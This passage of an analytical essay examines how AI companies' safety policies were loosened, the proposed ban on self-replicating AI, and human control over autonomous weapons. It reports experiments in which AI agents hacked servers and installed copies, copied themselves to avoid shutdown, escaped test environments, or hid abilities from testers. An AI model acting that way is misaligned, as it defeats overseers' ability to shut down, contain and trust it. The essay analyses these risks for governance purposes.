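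The evidence that safety levels held off a ban is therefore weak, but they did influence later laws. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but lets them choose the thresholds. The law does much more to stop companies from ignoring their frameworks than from weakening them, which they can do legally if they publish a justification.

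### How the promises changed

The changelog in the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists nine versions in under three years. The table shows the policy's main changes alongside those OpenAI made in 2025.

| Edition | Looser or vaguer | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Longest gap between tests doubles to six months. Sixfold safety buffer goes. Self-replication now triggers more testing instead of stronger safeguards | Adds a threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic cannot show a model is below a threshold, it must treat it as above |
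| Anthropic, March 2025 | Drops the promise to define each level's tests before reaching the level below | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Drops persuasion. Moves nuclear weapons and self-replication to a research list. Allows weaker safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without them | Gives AI self-improvement its own category |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing weights | |
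| Anthropic, February 2026 | Removes the unilateral promise to pause. Stops listing fixed safeguards for future levels | Requires risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |
| Anthropic, April to July 2026 | Fully unredacted risk reports need go to only 200 employees instead of all regular staff | Lets the trust that helps oversee the company request outside review |

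Some of these changes followed lessons from experience. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists its lapses under the 2023 version, including finishing one round of tests three days late. Staff had found that testing every three months left too little time to improve the tests. Anthropic also admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that nobody could yet predict such a buffer with confidence. Dropping a number that nobody could support was honest, but the company replaced it with informal estimates, and the concern that had prompted the number remained.

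The May 2025 change is more awkward because Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security rules in the same month that it first put ASL-3 safeguards into use. It argued that the few employees able to steal a model did not add much to the risk, which may be right. But narrowing a requirement just as it takes effect gives outsiders a reason to doubt the company's other requirements.

OpenAI originally treated a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests as a critical danger, but it later dropped the persuasion category. It reasoned that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that society as a whole had to deal with it. The blogger thezvi found this argument unconvincing in a review titled *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI kept a ban on using its products to manipulate political views, which moved the concern to a different policy without answering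 it.

### The growth of the rival clause

In 2023 Anthropic expected to loosen its restrictions substantially only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state recklessly building AI that was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. A year later, a footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) allowed it to lower its safeguards in a much more ordinary situation, if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that lowering them would then add little to the total danger. Anthropic would have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act.

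OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled it out. The clause required OpenAI to confirm what the rival had done, announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the rival's. But this last condition sets no fixed minimum, because it depends on what other companies do. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 10 on some scale and a rival released a model with safeguards of 4, OpenAI could lower its own to 5 and still be more protective. A third company with the same clause could then lower its safeguards too. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met that condition.

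In February 2026 Anthropic removed its unilateral promise to pause. It divided its policy into steps it would take whatever others did and recommendations for the whole industry, which it could not promise to follow alone. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company described a collective action problem, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen".

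Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its models now passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had also given ambiguous results. The federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. Some safeguards planned for higher levels, such as security against the most capable state hackers, might be impossible for one company. Anthropic could have defined those levels to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's intent. One executive told TIME, in remarks quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

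Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or strong evidence that every competitor that has one, or is close to having one, has contained the risk of catastrophe. If Anthropic were level with two rivals, one careful and one careless, it would have no lead and not every rival would be safe. Neither condition would then be met, although this is roughly the kind of race in which the original promise was most needed.

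thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Strictly, this was not a breach. Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, and it published the change before reaching the levels in question. It was erosion, though, since nobody had shown that the company could safely contain such models. The town council that allowed bigger yeast tanks because a rival town did had the same kind of reason.

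Anthropic's best defence is that the worry was always about danger to the world, which a lone pause might not reduce. This could well be true, but it is an argument that the old promise would not have worked, and anyone the promise reassured in 2023 had been told something else. *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes how such reasoning can reinforce itself, because looser commitments speed up development, which gives every company more reason to loosen them again.

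The promise had some effect while it lasted. Anthropic built ASL-3 safeguards and activated them in May 2025 without being certain that its model had crossed the threshold, and the company says the policy forced it to do the work.

### A model rated "Critical"

OpenAI's framework had its hardest test in 2026. Under its 2025 edition, a model is rated Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI was to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

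On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, after expert testers had seen the model find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combine them into a working attack. The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

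OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. It trained the model to refuse more harmful requests, added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber abilities. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 per cent for an earlier model. If ten such attempts were independent, Astra would have about a 41 per cent chance (0.915¹⁰) of refusing them all, so the other safeguards matter a good deal.

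The company also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, but it connects that pause with a separate incident that did not involve Astra. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that agents had got out of test environments and into other systems. These were literal failures of containment, the idea that AI safety levels borrow from laboratories.

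It is hard to say whether OpenAI kept its promise. Delaying parts of development is less than a halt, but the promise required a halt only until the company had specified adequate safeguards, and the company decided when it had. In its September announcement, OpenAI said the safeguards must "robustly prevent" misuse and "rapidly detect and contain" unauthorised actions. Two inspectors could easily disagree about whether they do. In its favour, OpenAI publicised an alarming result and held back a valuable product for several weeks. But the word "halt" had suggested a bright line, and the company applied a standard in practice.

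### Who checks the result

Under Anthropic's current policy, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report. The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model that could dramatically speed up research and the report's public version omits important information. Anthropic has also invited reviews that the policy did not require.

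In May 2026 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published two versions of a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report (METR, 2026). The second version anticipated changes to the report, so outside criticism can have some effect. In August Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, from very low to low.

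In its policy, Anthropic accepts that a developer may at first rely heavily on its models' limited abilities to argue that they will not carry out sabotage. This argument will weaken as developers make their models more capable.

Anthropic has also had to defend its record against a departing researcher who accused it of gambling with people's lives. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* quotes the company as saying it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", for which it cited the same Responsible Scaling Policy as evidence. The researcher and the company can both be right, because a company can have stronger safeguards than its competitors and still be unsafe.

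### How far the laboratory comparison holds

Biosafety levels mostly apply to germs that people have already studied, whereas Anthropic's higher AI safety levels described systems nobody had built. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2023 and compared the task to building an aeroplane while flying it. The recombinant DNA rules of 1976 are a closer match for the AI levels. NIH was also grading conjectural hazards in things that did not yet exist, and scientists with a stake in the work wrote the rules, just as Anthropic wrote its own.

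Even then, NIH had more independence, since it judged the hazards of other people's experiments and could withdraw their funding. An AI company chooses the threshold, runs the test and decides what the result means. New laws are changing this somewhat. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework explaining how its practices meet Californian and European requirements, and since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models itself.

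Biologists could also gather the kind of evidence that AI developers find hardest to obtain. The polyoma experiments took years, but *E. coli* K-12 changed little in that time. Anthropic says that by the time a laboratory trial of one model's biological knowledge finishes, more powerful models are available. A bacterium also cannot recognise an experiment and behave differently during it, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies both allow for models that hide their abilities from testers. Better tools can make a model more capable after release, so OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

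Biological containment has no good equivalent in AI either. The compromise at Asilomar worked because researchers could still learn what they wanted from weakened bacteria, but a weakened AI model would be hard to sell. Developers can restrict access to some abilities, as OpenAI did with Astra, but the general ability that makes a model dangerous is often what they are selling.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how hard it is to measure whether a model has reached a given level. In February 2026 the company set the threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. It reworded the definition in April and again in July. Under the July wording, a model would not cross the threshold if AI tools doubled the speed of research but other obstacles halved it, leaving progress at its old rate. Anthropic's reason is that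 steady progress is no sign of runaway acceleration. That is sensible, but a threshold that needs this much interpretation will not settle a disagreement about whether to stop.

### What AI should learn from 1975

In February 2025 scientists, historians and others returned to Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the recombinant DNA conference. Luis Campos, a historian who helped organise the meeting, told Michigan Public (2025) that the original had become "mythical" and that people invoked it in many different ways. In the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*, the organisers list AI among the puzzles facing biotechnology, alongside research on pathogens and the release of engineered organisms. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, the participants drafted 27 "entreaties".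 These are requests, unlike the rules set by the 1975 statement.

Admirers of the Asilomar conference see it as a precedent for acting early. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* says that people face the same choice with AI as they did with recombinant DNA, to shape the technology or let it shape them. The record supports part of this, since biologists raised the alarm and paused their work before anyone was hurt.

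Critics doubt that scientists should govern themselves at all. *Taking responsibility*, an essay on Asilomar's legacy, argues that self-regulation may win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but ultimately "has engendered reactive distrust". Critics also object to who takes part. A session at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science addressed the question "Who is in the room when we talk about AI?" (Ford School of Public Policy, *Parthasarathy speaks at AAAS Annual meeting about Asilomar’s legacy*, 2025). In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, drew up a set of AI principles at the Asilomar conference centre. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, class these among industry-driven principles and use the history of biotechnology to show their limits.

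The charge that relaxing safety rules causes distrust has some support from the 1970s, when relaxing the DNA rules made people more suspicious of scientists even though the evidence for doing so was fairly good. AI companies have taken the greater risk with public trust. NIH could point to the Falmouth workshop when it first loosened its rules, whereas Anthropic pointed mainly to its competitors in February 2026.

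## The proposed ban on AI systems that copy themselves

An AI company can loosen its own safety policy when its competitors give it a reason to. A limit that governments imposed on every developer would be harder to abandon. Scientists have proposed several such limits, and one of the best known is a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves.

### Two appeals and a deadline

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) agreed in Beijing on the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which lists five red lines. Under the first, no AI system "should be able to copy or improve itself" unless people both explicitly approve and help. The rule covers both exact copies and new systems "of similar or greater abilities". The signers wanted governments to register the largest models and developers to prove that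 their systems would not cross the lines.

The worry is that people could lose the ability to switch off an AI system that copies itself. A company can shut down a model that runs only on its own computers, but if the model has spread to other people's computers, somebody has to find and disable every copy.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to agree on international red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* reported more than 200 signatories, including ten Nobel laureates and senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but none of those companies' chief executives. The appeal doesn't specify the lines. Its organisers give examples without endorsing any. Some concern weapons, and one would prohibit systems "capable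 of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".

The organisers also point to what governments have already agreed, but none of it bans self-copying. The American and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Council of Europe's AI treaty, which opened for signature that year, protects human rights and does not regulate any particular technology. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells developers to assess the risk of losing control of a model.

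On 30 November 2026, a month before the Global Call's deadline, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) says Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham also warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. But "humans must keep control" is a principle, and two inspectors could disagree about whether almost any company was following it. Because Britain plans to negotiate next year, the Global Call looks certain to miss its deadline.

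### Four acts in one sentence

Copying a file is easy, so researchers define self-replication more narrowly. The system must create a separate, running copy with the same functions, and that copy must keep working if someone shuts the original down. The Beijing sentence is broader and combines four acts.

- **Copying on instruction.** A person tells the system to install itself on another computer, and it does.
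- **Copying unprompted.** The system does this while working on something else, or to avoid a shutdown.
- **Obtaining computers and money.** A copy needs somewhere to run, and somebody has to pay for it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) uses that name for systems that could support and extend their own operation economically without human involvement.
- **Designing a successor.** The system builds a different model that is as capable or more so.

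The table applies the Beijing wording to four cases.

| Case | Does the wording forbid it? | What could a monitor detect? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent launches ten copies of itself as helpers | Unclear. The user approved the task but perhaps not the helpers | The company running the servers can count them. Outsiders can't |
| An agent makes a routine backup of a model's weights | Yes, if nobody helps it, even though an engineer approved the backup | A large file transfer, which looks like theft to anyone who doesn't know about the approval |
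| A model writes training code for the next model | Not while people approve and help | Company records show the code and the training run, but not how well anyone understood them |
| An escaped copy runs on a stranger's computer | Yes | Perhaps the transfer. The copy itself may be hard to find |

Helpers are usually extra sessions of a model on the same servers, so the company can stop them, and they would not count as separate copies under the researchers' definition. A backup doesn't run. The literal wording covers backups only because it requires assistance as well as approval, and the Global Call's example avoids this by requiring only authorisation. Careful drafting could exempt both helpers and backups.

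The ban is mainly meant to prevent escaped copies, and how easily a monitor could catch one depends on the model's size. Moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would probably look suspicious, according to experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. If each parameter (one of the learned numbers) takes half a byte, a model with 5 trillion parameters fills about 2,500 gigabytes, and a model with 26 billion fills 13. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes running a one-billion-parameter model from a 768-megabyte file on a cheap home computer. A transfer of that size would be easy to miss, but a model that small can't do much, and Saxton's tried to turn on a garage light that did not exist.

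### From Fudan to RepliBench

In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that AI had already crossed the line (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*). They tested two freely downloadable models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. They connected each model to software that let it type commands, gave it a folder containing its own files, and told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". Without further human help, Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine. Neither model refused in any trial. In one failed trial the system shut down its own model, apparently treating it as a possible conflicting program.

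The task was easy, which limits what the result shows. The systems had everything they needed in one folder, copied themselves onto the same machine, and faced no security. They also did not have to earn money or find a computer. The team reported that a system could avoid shutdown by copying itself first, but in that test the researchers had added code ordering it to do so. The small number of trials matters less, because a single clean success shows that self-copying is possible.

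In March 2025, a larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), found that 11 of 32 systems could copy themselves, including one small enough to run on a personal computer. It also reported cases in which a system working on an unrelated task learned that people meant to shut it down, and copied itself without being instructed to. These cases are much closer to what the signers in Beijing feared, although the researchers had designed the scenario to test for this behavior.

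The British government's AI Security Institute took a different approach in 2025 with *RepliBench*, which tests the separate abilities a system would need to spread in the real world: getting hold of its weights, installing them elsewhere, obtaining money or computing power, and avoiding removal. On 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best of seven models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds on only 7 per cent of its attempts would pass (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). All the models failed the test of getting past a financial service's identity check.

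The institute thought that a model unable to do all of these tasks probably could not replicate on its own. It did not claim that a model able to do each task could replicate, since the model might still fail to combine them.

### The 2026 results

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested the whole sequence. Air, Volkov and colleagues told agents to break into a deliberately weak server and install a working AI system there (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). The table gives some results for the first server.

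| Model | Attempts | Refusals | Working copies | Success when it did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Only the Qwen model, which anyone can download, copied itself. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed a different Qwen model instead. The 81 per cent figure therefore measures skill at hacking and installation. The Beijing wording also would not cover what Claude did, because Claude did not copy "itself" and the model it installed was much worse at the same task.

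In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first instruction.

Like a disease, such a system would keep spreading only if each copy produced, on average, more than one new copy before someone removed it. With a success rate of 33 per cent, each copy would have to attack more than three servers as weak as these. With 6 per cent, the rate that another Qwen model achieved at the third step of a chain, it would have to attack about 17. Better defences would raise these numbers. The security expert Jamieson O'Reilly, quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and thought that even moderate monitoring would make the results look much less frightening.

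In October, the Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, whether small models could spread without a data centre. They concluded that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer can do many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes the main experiments. The researchers got a 26-billion-parameter model to run, very slowly, across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each. They also placed an AI program on one of eight simulated devices and told it to spread. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials.

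Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They think a self-copying program of this kind would double its numbers every few days. If it doubled every three days and nobody removed any copies, one copy would become a million in about two months.

The software executive Gregory Kurtzer objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and left the devices without passwords. The researchers had conceded much of this. Saxton reports that they called the results an upper bound and wrote that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The experiment is good evidence that the steps can work together, but weak evidence about how far such a program would spread on real networks.

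Reviewers of the overall evidence are cautious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that the abilities needed for loss of control did not appear consistently in AI systems in ordinary use. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rate the evidence on replication "speculative" because the two studies they reviewed pointed in opposite directions. But their review covered only systems available up to mid-2025, before the release of the models that did best in the Palisade and Anthropic tests. They also doubt that responsible researchers could ever run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities. For self-copying, such a test might mean releasing a system onto other people's computers.

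### What a system can do and what it does

Whether the Fudan team was right that AI had crossed the line depends on the words "should be able to", which make the line about ability. The researchers had told the systems to copy themselves, so no system acted without human approval. But the systems could presumably have copied themselves without it.

A capability line limits what a system can do, and a conduct line limits what it does. A speed limit is a conduct line. A ban on cars that can go faster than 55 miles per hour would be a capability line, and most cars would violate it however slowly they were driven. If the Beijing sentence is read as a capability line, AI systems had already crossed it for simple copying by the end of 2024, but the first Fudan trials did not violate it as a conduct line. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, an article by the computer scientist Stuart Russell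 and others, uses conduct wording: AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves".

Developers can pass a capability line without deciding to. Self-copying mostly takes general skills that companies are trying to improve, such as writing code, fixing errors and managing computers. Pan and colleagues saw successful copying only in models above a certain score on a general test, and the success rate rose from 10 per cent at 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent at 123 billion. Claude Opus went from 6 to 81 per cent on Palisade's task in nine months, which could easily have happened without anyone at Anthropic aiming for it. A developer finds out by testing the finished model, and it can't take the ability back if it has already published the weights.

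A line based on capability also requires someone to decide how often a system must succeed at copying itself, and against what defences, before it counts as capable. Anthropic and OpenAI have both stopped treating self-replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, so their policies no longer provide that threshold.

A ban on self-copying can still hold after AI systems become able to copy themselves, much as countries with nuclear weapons have refrained from using them. But the first serious breach may be impossible to undo. World Economic Forum contributors therefore want developers to show before release that a system will not break the ban, rather than only face penalties afterwards.

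That is hard to show because the evidence on what systems do unprompted is thin and hard to interpret. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when under pressure to keep a service running. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a harder version, in which an automated process keeps shutting down the agent's services. But starting more copies is an ordinary way to keep an overloaded service running, so an agent that does so may simply be carrying out its task, unless it ignores a quota or an instruction not to spread. Refusals are also a poor guide, since GPT-5.4 refused more than half of Palisade's requests and still succeeded in a third of the remaining attempts.

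### Has AI research already emptied the self-improvement clause?

The Beijing statement treats building an equal or better successor as a form of copying. AI companies now use their models for much of the work of building the next ones. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that Anthropic published data in June 2026 suggesting that the most advanced models had sped up coding, debugging and research. The company said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little human input, might arrive sooner than people expected.

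None of this clearly breaks the clause, because people still approve the work and take part in it. But the clause sets no minimum for how much they must do. Suppose building a model takes 1,000 decisions. People make all of them for the first model, 200 for the second, and only one for the third, the decision to approve it. All three models had human approval, and the first two clearly had human assistance. The third might satisfy the Beijing wording, depending on what counts as assistance, and it would satisfy the Global Call's example, which requires only authorisation. That example also covers only "significant" improvement, and what counts as significant is a matter of judgement.

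The clause would therefore restrict very little of what companies do now, though it would still forbid a system from starting to train its successor without anyone's permission. No government adopted the clause, so this isn't erosion in the strict sense. A more precise version could name decisions that people must make themselves, such as starting any training run above a certain size. An inspector could check that someone had signed off on the decision, but not whether that person had understood the plan.

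A stricter clause would also forbid some research that safety advocates want. Anthropic has studied whether models can help with alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. If models can help, a ban on AI improving AI would slow work on safety as well as capabilities.

Scientific American reports that Anthropic thinks the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. This proposal differs from the Beijing clause because it would limit the pace of the work regardless of who did it.

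The Beijing sentence's ban on unauthorised copying could last longer if governments adopted it separately from the clause on self-improvement. Leading developers want AI to speed up their research and have considerable influence over the rules, so a strict self-improvement clause would face the kind of pressure that has weakened other bright lines. But hardly any legitimate business wants copies of its models running where it can't control or charge for them.

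### The case for the line and the problem of enforcing it

World Economic Forum contributors suggest that a red line should be clear, forbid something obviously unacceptable and apply everywhere. A ban on escaped copies does well on the last two criteria, and exempting helpers and backups could make it clear. Advocates also argue that rival countries share an interest in avoiding a disaster that would cross borders. The agreement among Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing gives this argument some support, although getting governments to agree on inspections is much harder than getting scientists to agree on a sentence.

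Support for red lines in general may not mean much in practice. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists Z.ai as a signatory. Z.ai also made GLM-5.2, the model that spread to all eight devices in Anthropic's test, and a capability line might well have forbidden the company to publish it. Signing the appeal did not commit Z.ai to any particular line, so it was not hypocritical to do both.

Critics can reply that nobody could enforce a ban. People who release harmful software on purpose will ignore it, and Air and colleagues treat deliberate release as one of the two main dangers. Small models can run on devices that no regulator watches. World Economic Forum contributors themselves acknowledge that laws differ between countries, that enforcers have limited resources and that the technology changes quickly.

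These objections mean that some people would get away with breaking the rule, as some do with laws against computer viruses. A ban could still bind the companies that train the largest models. Those models need data centres, which are hard to hide, and a regulator could test the models before release. The ban could also make a company liable if its agent copied itself without permission, which would give the company a reason to watch its agents closely.

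Enforcement is much harder for small models that are already public. If Zhou and Freeman are right, such models will be able to copy themselves across poorly protected devices by the end of 2026, about when the Global Call's deadline passes. Governments negotiating in 2027 could still forbid people to release a self-copying system, but the public would already have models with that ability.

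## Human control over weapons that select their own targets

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons since 2014, a decade before scientists in Beijing proposed the ban on self-copying AI. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Most governments say they want binding rules, but the procedure they have been using lets any country that wants such weapons block an agreement. AI companies have also set limits on military use of their models, and one is in court after refusing to drop its limits.

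### Two definitions

The UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross define autonomous weapon systems as weapons that "select targets and apply force without human intervention", according to UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*. The Red Cross explained in 2021 that someone switches the weapon on, and it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general description of a target. The user does not choose the particular target, or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

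The US Defense Department issued its rule, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator", including weapons that an operator can override.

The two definitions are nearly identical, but they classify some weapons differently. The directive does not apply to mines, whereas the Red Cross considers them rudimentary autonomous weapons. The directive also has a "semi-autonomous" class for weapons that attack only targets, or groups of targets, that an operator has selected. If a sailor fires a missile at a group of warships and the missile picks one of them, the weapon is semi-autonomous under the directive. Under the Red Cross definition it is arguably autonomous, because nobody chose which ship to hit.

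US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the department can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot, although people often assume it does.

### Meaningful control and appropriate judgment

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Its supporters usually mean that the people using a weapon understand how it will behave, know the situation they are using it in, can intervene in time, and will be held accountable for the result. The American directive instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials have explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation. A commander might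 exercise enough judgment by deciding when and where to activate a weapon, without approving each strike.

Both phrases are standards, because two observers can disagree about what is "meaningful" as easily as about what is "appropriate." Campaigners often present "meaningful human control," which sounds stricter, as a red line. The table shows how both phrases apply to four weapons.

| Weapon | Autonomous for the Red Cross? | Autonomous under the US directive? | Meaningful control? | Appropriate judgment? |
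|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Yes, in a rudimentary way | The directive does not apply | No. Nobody knows who will step on it, or when | The directive does not ask |
| Gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship | Yes | Yes, but usually exempt from senior review if sailors supervise it | Probably. The targets are narrow and the crew can switch it off | Yes |
| Drone that finishes its attack after losing its radio link | Only if it chooses the target | Only if it chooses the target | Probably, if the operator chose the target moments earlier | Probably. Officials could also approve a drone that chooses |
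| System whose operator approves each target in seconds | No | No | Doubtful | Open to argument |

A small difference in a drone's behaviour can determine whether it counts as autonomous. Suppose an operator picks out a tank, jamming cuts the radio link, and the drone follows the tank for the last 500 metres. The drone is not autonomous under either definition, because a person chose the target. If it loses the tank behind some trees and attacks the next vehicle it detects, both definitions count it as autonomous. The 2012 edition of the directive clearly said that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle must not select new targets after losing contact. But an outsider could rarely tell from the wreckage whether a drone had followed this rule, because the difference lies in its software.

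Rapid approval is a problem for both definitions because a person does act before every strike. If a system proposes 180 targets a day and an operator spends 20 seconds on each, checking them all takes an hour. If a tenth of the proposals are mistaken and the operator notices a third of the mistakes, 12 of the 18 mistaken proposals still lead to strikes. The review time and error rate match those in a 2024 report by the Israeli magazine +972. Intelligence officers told the magazine that some of them had spent about 20 seconds on each person marked for attack in Gaza by a system called Lavender, although they knew it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts checked every target independently.

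A bright line is possible if it restricts something other than the quality of control, such as what a weapon targets or where and when it operates. The UN and the Red Cross want to ban autonomous weapons that target people. An inspector with access to a weapon's software could check fairly easily whether it searches for human bodies or only for incoming missiles. The two organizations also want limits on where, when and for how long other autonomous weapons may operate. Governments could set these limits as numbers, such as two square kilometres for 30 minutes. Like a speed limit, such numbers would sometimes forbid harmless uses.

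### What armies have done so far

Jamming gives soldiers in Ukraine a strong reason to let drones carry out more of the attack themselves. Both armies have used drones that keep tracking a target after the operator selects it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the success rate of attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At those rates, an army that used to need about seven drones to hit one vehicle would need one or two.

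It is much less certain that drones have begun choosing whom to attack. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that any had selected and killed a person. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) describes a growing deployment of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. However, the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed any battlefield use by August 2026, according to *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (Keaten, 2026). These two accounts probably differ partly over definitions, since a drone that follows a target its operator chose is autonomous only in a loose sense. Keaten adds that ground robots in Ukraine mostly carry supplies and evacuate people, and that efforts to arm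 them have been limited.

In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the American military says that humans make the final decisions. This assurance is hard to test because it could be true whether officers study each target for an hour or approve it in 20 seconds.

The fighting has therefore not clearly broken the line against machines choosing their own targets, but it has made closely related practices ordinary. It has also made the line harder to defend, because once a drone can follow one tank without a radio link, letting it attack a second tank of the same type looks like a small improvement. Volokh's mechanism of lowered cost applies here, since much of the software that tracks a chosen vehicle could also help a drone find one.

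### How a treaty became "an instrument"

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with five protocols on particular weapons. In a 1995 protocol, governments banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used them widely. Campaigners hoped to repeat this with autonomous weapons. Informal meetings began in 2014, and a formal group of experts first met in 2017. In 2019 governments endorsed non-binding guiding principles under which people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons.

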